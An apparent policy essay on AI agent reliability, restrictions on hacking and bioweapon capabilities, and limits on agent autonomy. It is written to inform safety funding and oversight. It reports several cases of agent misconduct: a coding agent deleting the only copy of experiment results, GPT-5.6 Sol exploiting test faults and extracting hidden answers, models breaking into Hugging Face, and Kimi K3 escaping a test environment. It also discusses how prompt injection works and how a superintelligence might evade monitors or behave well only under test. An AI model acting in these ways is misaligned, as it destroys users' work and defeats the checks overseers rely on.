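Robustness and reliability work tries to make accidents rarer, whereas governments usually respond after they happen. Part of this work concerns adversarial inputs, which people design to make a system misbehave. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page carries it out. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes resistance to such attacks from the ability to cope with broken tools, changed surroundings and reworded instructions.

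Researchers also try to make agents consistent, so that they do as well on the tenth attempt as on the first, and calibrated, so that they succeed on 80% of the tasks where they report 80% confidence. For long tasks, detecting and undoing mistakes along the way may matter most.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets through 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it averages one error in 10,000 steps, the chance rises to about 90%.

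Attackers can also exploit a low failure rate by trying repeatedly. If an agent resists 99.9% of prompt injections, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker would do better by learning from failed attempts.

Error correction helps because a mistake does no lasting harm if someone catches and reverses it. The table assumes one mistake per 1,000 steps.

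| What happens to the mistakes | Chance of 1,000 steps with no lasting mistake |
|---|---|
| Nobody catches any | 37% |
| Someone catches 90% and can undo all of those | 90% |
| Someone catches 90%, but a fifth of all mistakes are irreversible | 76% |
| Someone catches them all, but a fifth are irreversible | 82% |

In the last row, faster or more accurate detection after the agent has acted can't raise the figure. To raise it, someone would have to stop the irreversible actions before the agent took them.

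*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory contained the only copy of results from an experiment that had been running for weeks, but the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

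### What agents do after a mistake

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The runs in the first two fields also had a label for every step.

The errors were far from independent. After a correct step, software agents got the next one wrong 3.0% of the time, but after a wrong step the figure was 40.4%. For computer use, it rose from 5.3% to 58.1%. (Some of this jump may come from hard tasks, on which an agent errs often throughout, and not from one error causing the next.)

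Clustering leaves more runs without mistakes but makes the others worse. At the software agents' rates, about 43% of runs of average length, 28 steps, would contain no mistakes, compared with only about 25% if the same number of mistakes fell independently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, likewise calls independence a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and describes outcomes that are either fine or catastrophically derailed.

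One cause of errors is that agents build on their own earlier work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that leaves out a filter when preparing a data table. The agent treats the table as correct in every later step, so its final answer can be internally consistent and still wrong.

After their first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Rahman and colleagues call these recovery figures directional because they rest on smaller samples. Software agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests and error messages led them back to the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because their environment gave little indication of whether a fix had worked.

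*ASIWorld* (2026), which puts agents in a simulated survival world, found a similar pattern. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them. This is a bad sign for the accidents that matter most here, because a power grid or a virology laboratory may give no error message until the damage is done.

#### Using a second model as a checker

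A separate checker could supply the missing feedback. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. None found it in more than a third of cases on software and computer-use tasks. The team then trained a small model, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs, and it did better than the much larger models.

Using Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task also raised success rates, from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Like averaging many answers, this works only where an agent can make several attempts before any of them takes effect.

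### How consistent the best models are

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times. From these answers, the team estimated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 if it answered each question in a group four times.

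The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires all 16 tries to be right, they averaged 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. With its single-try accuracy of 97.8%, it would have scored only 70% if its errors were independent, but it failed the same few questions nearly every time. For the same reason, giving it four tries and counting any success raised its score only to 97.9%. Repetition would do little to remove its remaining errors, while the weakest model improved from 68.7% to 83.6% with four tries.

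About three-quarters of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning did little for those. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. An operator whose agent misreads screens can't fix the problem by paying for more reasoning.

These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable. Human testers working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them 16 times on each question.

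*EarthRecord* (2026) found a similar mix of errors on 226 questions about satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 correctly in all three passes, 20 incorrectly in all three, and only 13 inconsistently.

#### Reliability over two years

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail 20% of the time and asked agents to rate their own confidence.

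Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Calibration improved noticeably. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. A model's consistency score can therefore fall when it learns to do a task it previously always failed. This may explain part of the flat trend, but it can't explain the trouble with reworded instructions.

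### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures progress by the length of tasks an agent can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent itself works.

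METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Agents did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

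A 50% horizon is a poor guide to safe use. If the risk of failure built up evenly over a task, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. But its data show that risk doesn't build up evenly. On tasks near its horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An operator who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the agent for much longer tasks than an even build-up of risk would allow.

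The same proportional increase in task length also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian's (2026) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

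Cheating can make the measure almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives estimates of about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

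### Whether companies would pay for it anyway

Nielsen advises leaving safety work to companies when the market supplies it. This seems to fit reliability well, because customers want agents that work. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, had already raised the concern that safety research may duplicate ordinary progress. It compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to focus on goals that greater capability doesn't achieve by itself.

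By that test, later evidence on reliability is mixed. In Humanity's First Exam, models rank in almost the same order by consistency as by single-try accuracy, and only two neighbouring pairs swap places. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a model that is often wrong can't be right 16 times in a row. New versions also improved quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%. Rabanser and colleagues found much slower progress, but the newest models they tested came out before both Fable versions.

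Companies can also act quickly on a failure that has embarrassed them. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Buyers may also put pressure on companies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms set minimum results for agents before testing begins.

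The best reply is that customers pay to prevent losses they would bear themselves. Suppose an agent saves a company $100 per task, but one task in a million does $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1,000 per task, so society would be better off without the agent. If the company could lose at most $10 million before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be only $10 per task, and it would keep using the agent.

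Rare failures are also expensive to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent fails catastrophically less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe. Few customers could afford that many runs of a task that takes hours, and a company that paid for the tests would share the benefit with its competitors.

The objection is therefore strong against funding general improvements in accuracy and consistency, but much weaker against funding tests for rare and severe failures, especially those that would harm outsiders. Laws that made companies pay for such harm would shift more of this testing to them.

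### Whether reliability makes bad aims more dangerous

Jha and colleagues' worry about hallucination applies to reliability too, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes is also better at carrying out a harmful plan. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share. They also warn that good reliability scores could encourage companies to deploy an agent too early.

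Suppose reliability work cuts an agent's error rate from one step in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Accidents fall to about a tenth of their previous number. But a harmful plan that needs 1,000 correct steps becomes about two and a half times as likely to succeed, and one that needs 10,000 goes from almost no chance of success to 37%. For the shorter plan, the work reduces total harm only if accidents now cause more than about 1.6 times as much expected harm as deliberate plans. That seems likely for today's agents, but it is much less likely for a superintelligence, or if only permanent disasters count, since those usually take longer plans.

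One reply is that an agent plotting against people, unlike an honest agent, may never get another chance if someone catches it. Good monitoring could therefore offset some of what the agent gains from making fewer mistakes.

Consistency also makes bad behaviour easier to find. If a fault appears in every run, a tester will see it in the first one, but if it appears in one run in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. This advantage disappears if the agent can recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

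The objections that a grant is redundant and that it is harmful also weaken each other. If companies will make agents reliable whatever charities do, charitable money adds little to either the benefit or the danger.

How much a reliability improvement helps safety depends largely on whether it is inside the agent or outside it. Training an agent to notice and repair its own mistakes helps it pursue any aim it has, whereas a checker that people control can stop the agent when it does something they don't want. Scout is outside the agents it checks, but Rahman and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually acquire the same skill. That would make them better at ordinary work but remove some of the protection of keeping the skill separate.

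### Which methods would still matter for a superintelligence

Nobody can test these methods on a superintelligence, so the table sorts them by what they assume about the system's aims.

| Method | Does it assume the system is trying to do as it is told? | Use against a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Training an agent to be consistent and correct itself | Yes | Helps if its aims are good, and adds to the danger if they are bad |
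| Asking an agent how confident it is | Yes, because it could misreport | Little, without a separate way to check its honesty |
| Making an agent resist prompt injection | Yes, because this protects whatever aims it has | Helps if its aims are good |
| Making monitors resist attack | No | Important, if the monitor can follow what it is watching |
| Having a separate checker inspect long runs | No | Useful only while the checker can judge the work |
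| Keeping backups and other means of undoing damage | No | Limited to damage that the system can't extend to the backups |

Resistance to attack has the clearest long-term use, but mainly in monitors. A superintelligence trying to evade its monitors could search for inputs that fool them, much as human attackers now search for inputs that fool agents. A monitor that resisted only the attacks people had already thought of would offer little protection.

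It is less clear whether separate checkers would help with both mid-capability systems and superintelligence. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct, even though most of those agents were probably not trying to hide anything. An agent that was trying to could leave far fewer signs. Scout's results on ordinary mistakes are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect deception. Researchers could test this by instructing agents to sabotage a task without a checker noticing, then measuring how much the checker misses. A funder who wants reliability work to help at both stages should fund that experiment before funding work to raise consistency by another few points.

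## Restrictions on dangerous capabilities

Restrictions on dangerous capabilities take effect before an agent acts, whereas a separate checker has to catch harmful actions as they happen. Developers apply these restrictions mostly to hacking and to biology that could help someone make a weapon. Developers can test a model for these skills, remove related material from its training data, block requests or send them to a weaker model, vet users, or withhold the model.

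### Testing against a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer takes stronger precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model was over such a threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company did so because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons.

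Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the choice of test. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so anyone can download and modify it. The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

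Moonshot's own test also requires a model to run code of its choosing, but on other software, such as the Linux kernel, and K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. K3 would therefore have fallen below a threshold of "can take over a real program" on one test and crossed it on the other. The score of zero also does not rule out some ability. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, a model able to solve 7% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of scoring zero.

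Safeguards can also hinder testing. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its filters blocked some of their questions or sent them to a weaker model, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes. An evaluator needs access to the model without its filters to learn what an attacker could do after bypassing them.

### Removing material from training data

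The best evidence for removing training data comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They then retrained the models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine might recover much of what the filter removed.

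In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic reported that filtering training data cut a model's above-chance score on questions about weapons by a third. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. The method worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model, though tiny by the standards of 2026, learned medicine as if it had trained with about 7,000 times less computing power.

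#### The Kimi case

Hacking skills have proved harder to remove. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
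| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. An attacker might recover those points by making more attempts. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that each model had three attempts at a task. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, a fourth would raise the released model's score to 89%. But models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so an attacker would probably need somewhat more than one extra attempt to make up for the cuts.

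Moonshot had found that the model's hacking skill rose steadily with more training, and traced the rise to security material scattered through general data and security tasks among the training exercises. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks. The hacking skill that remained suggests that much of this skill comes with being good at software. Anthropic similarly calls Claude Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity a direct result of its broader ability to understand and modify complex programs.

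Timing may explain some of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start and Moonshot was improving an existing model. The subjects also differ. A model can't easily deduce the results of a laboratory experiment it has never read about, but it can find a flaw in a program by reading it. Filtering therefore looks more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, at least until models are good enough at biology to work out the missing facts.

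### Filters, weaker models and vetted users

Request filters are meant to keep most people from using dangerous skills that the model still has. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that flag suspect requests. When they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered it instead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. With the filters on, Fable 5 completed none of the offensive tasks in Anthropic's hacking tests. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would defeat the filters on any request, and didn't find one. Tricks that work only on particular requests could still exist.

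When a filter flags a harmless session, a weaker model's answer does less damage than a refusal, and most flagged sessions are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a filter flags 40,000 sessions, including 99 of those 100. Only about one in 400 flagged sessions is malicious. The rest come from students, doctors and security staff. Anthropic warns on its help pages that routine security work on Fable 5 will often go to the weaker model, as will a large fraction of questions in fields with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology.

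Vetting is meant to help the people whom filters hinder. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered security professionals three tiers of access with fewer blocks. But this means a company now decides which defenders get an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry, because access to the best models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data. A technician at a small hospital may need these capabilities as much as one at a large bank, but find it harder to qualify.

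### Withholding a model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important programs, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) committed up to $100 million in credits for this work. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

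Mythos Preview's jump in cyber ability was real but uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In three of ten attempts, the model completed one simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which no other model completed.

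Mythos Preview's advantage in *finding* flaws is much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, but the partners were also spending far more on looking. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

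If the trend held, other leading models would have caught up with Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws by around November. Withholding the model could therefore give defenders a head start of about seven months. How much that helps depends on how fast they repair flaws. If they repaired 20% of the remaining flaws each month, about 21% would be left after seven months, compared with about 70% if they repaired 5% a month. Funders could make restrictions more effective by paying for repairs, since flaws fixed during the delay stay fixed after it ends.

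#### When open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models permanently end the head start, because nobody can recall the files or force users to keep the filters. The British and American testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Three months later, K3's successor solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's rule that its open-weight releases should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But this threshold rises whenever the leading companies release a stronger model. If a closed model could shut down a national power grid, the rule would allow a later open-weight model that could do the same. The cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability also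 left it below DeepSeek's open-weight model, so an attacker who wanted more capability could have downloaded that one instead.

Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to run safety tests because the model had become better at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders time, but it doesn't make the eventual release less dangerous unless the developer changes the model.

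Filtering training data matters most for these models because their developers can't rely on filtering requests, but too few researchers work on it. The commercial market for closed models does little to fill this gap. A grant to test filtering out biological data on a large open-weight model, including whether an attacker could restore the knowledge with a search engine, would help.

### What the law requires

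Current law mostly requires developers to assess dangerous capabilities and report on them. It rarely sets the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to assess, but leaves each signatory to define which risks are unacceptable.

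California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, but they choose their own thresholds. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It covers both cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with weapons. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

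As written, federal rules are looser. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have enough hacking capability to count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified and does not cover biology. Developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

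Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed one through export controls, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos or Fable models, wherever that person was and even if they worked for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic responded by suspending Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that this frustrated the security companies that had been using them for defence.

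On 26 June the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, after judging that Anthropic had adequate safeguards to keep the model from the wrong people (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). It lifted the remaining controls the following week. The episode showed that the government can stop a release within days, but because there was no published threshold for using this power, other developers could not tell which model it would stop next.

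Two of the bills before Congress would give this a firmer legal basis in different ways. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalise what the administration already does. They call the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three main bills. China has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws.

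### Models that stay inside the company

Rules about release don't restrict models that developers never release. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

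The year's incidents support Anthropic on this point. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them, so a ban on release would not have prevented the break-in. Internal models may also work with fewer filters and closer to valuable assets, such as the company's code and the weights of other models. A company that withholds its best model from customers but uses it to build the next one reduces misuse without slowing progress toward superintelligence.

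The laws differ on models used only inside a company. The federal scheme counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so a model with no release date may never enter it. The EU's Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. California's law goes furthest, requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and regularly send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries give officials some warning but no power to stop the use.

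### Misuse and an AI's own recklessness

Most of these tools are meant to stop people from misusing a model. The first disaster may instead come from an agent that uses a dangerous skill on its own initiative, like the agent in the example that hacks a grid operator to cut an electricity bill. A filter that checks only the user's request wouldn't flag "reduce our electricity costs". Vetting users wouldn't help either, since the data centre's managers are honest. It might even increase the risk, because vetted users get models with fewer blocks and often run the systems where an accident would do the most damage.

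In August, Kimi K3 did something similar on a small scale when it escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts. It did this without anyone asking it for help with hacking. The main advantage of removing a capability over guarding it is that a model without the skill could not have done this, whoever was using it and whatever it was told.

Some filters could cover both dangers if they checked the agent's work as well as the user's request. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious for a second check. In a long task, such a probe might detect when an agent switched from accounting to breaking into a computer. Developers would need to test it on innocent requests that could lead an agent to hack, since a probe that catches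 malicious users might still miss these cases.

| Tool | Misuse by people | Reckless use by the AI | Against a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing against a threshold | Shows which models need protection | Helps if the test includes innocent tasks that tempt the model | Unreliable if the system can hide its abilities |
| Removing training data | Works best for facts that are hard to find or deduce | Works equally well, whatever the cause | Weak, because the system could rediscover what was missing |
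| Filtering and rerouting | Works on closed models | Works only if the filter watches the agent's actions | Weak if the system can make harmful steps look harmless |
| Vetting users | Works if the checks are sound | Does almost nothing | Does almost nothing |
| Withholding release | Works until others catch up or someone steals the weights | Protects outsiders only if the developer can contain the model | Limits access, but the developer still has to control it |

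The last column is bleak because a superintelligence trained without any hacking textbooks could still work out the techniques in them, and better ones. Restrictions therefore lower *p*₁ much more than *p*₂. Most of the effect on *p*₁ comes from restricting biological capabilities, because a single successful biological attack could kill far more people than a typical cyberattack.

Thresholds could still help with superintelligence if they applied to the ability to do AI research. A government could press MIRI's "off switch" when models reached a measured level of research ability, which would lower *q* in the two-stage calculation. It would have to act early, because models could improve substantially between tests. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the leading models' efficiency at running experiments has doubled every three months. If that continued and developers tested twice a year, a model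 just under the threshold at one test could be four times as efficient by the next. The threshold would therefore have to be no higher than a quarter of the level considered dangerous.

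## Limits on agent autonomy

Developers can leave a model's abilities intact and still restrict what it does with them. An agent that knows how to break into a power company's computers can't do so from a machine with no outside connection, and doing so is much harder if a person has to approve each step. These limits work whether a user means harm or the agent is careless, so they suit a system that is skilled but short-sighted.

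### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers ranked machines by autonomy long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

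| Level | User's role | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the task, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only to authorise certain risky steps |
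| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch |

Autonomy differs from the range of things an agent can do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day without supervision, which makes it highly autonomous, but it can do very little. Another agent may have dozens of tools but stop for feedback before using any of them. A developer can therefore make an agent safer by restricting its tools or by involving people more often.

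An agent's autonomy doesn't have to rise with its capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a large company's scheme for governing its agents, in which capability informs an agent's level of autonomy but doesn't determine it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action. Under such a scheme, an agent could read security logs freely but need approval to change a firewall.

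### How each limit works

Narrow permissions restrict what an agent can reach. An agent that summarises a customer database needs to read it but not to delete anything, and a read-only account prevents deletion even if the agent attempts it. Arthur, in *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, reviews sixteen months of public incidents and blames them on ordinary lapses, such as a permission nobody narrowed or a password nobody changed. But individually harmless permissions can be harmful in combination. An agent that may read private email and may also post on the web can publish the email.

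Isolating an agent from the internet keeps its mistakes inside a closed environment. This works for tests and some programming, but an agent that books flights has to go online. A developer can instead allow a short list of sites, which offers less protection because those sites may have flaws.

Human approval works best for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money, publishing a file or deleting the only copy of something. Ordinary software should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges a danger will probably also misjudge whether to ask about it.

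Caps on spending and running time limit the damage an agent can do, even if no one notices it. An agent with a $50 prepaid card can't waste $5,000. A time cap also forces a pause in which someone can look at what the agent has been doing. Neither cap helps much if the agent can do serious harm in its first minute.

Staged widening of authority means starting an agent under close supervision and relaxing it as good results accumulate. Utah is trying this in medicine.

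### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health. The system can prescribe only pre-approved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. The second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In this stage, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the doctor moves from approver to observer.

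These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 600 prescriptions with no serious error, it could still be as high as 0.5%. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases, and KSL quotes the company's medical adviser as saying it had tested more than 10,000 cases. Those tests help, though the company ran them itself.

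The weekly samples have a similar weakness, since they can miss rare faults. If doctors check 50 prescriptions a week, they have a 92% chance of spotting a fault in the first week if it affects one prescription in 20. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is about 5% a week, and they would need 14 weeks to have an even chance of finding it. That delay may be acceptable for skin cream, since patients have weekly check-ins and can stop using it. It would be reckless to accept the same delay for an agent that runs a power grid, where even the first error might be disastrous.

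In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI declined to renew, doctors called 31% of its decisions overly cautious. One of Doctronic's chief executives said the company could tune the system to approve more. Doing so may well be right, but the case shows that reviews can create pressure to loosen a system as well as to tighten it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

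Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board said it had learned of the pilot only once the system was running. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objects to the staged design itself because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This objection is strongest if the stages advance automatically. Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, so that pilot has not advanced quickly.

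### The case against fully autonomous agents

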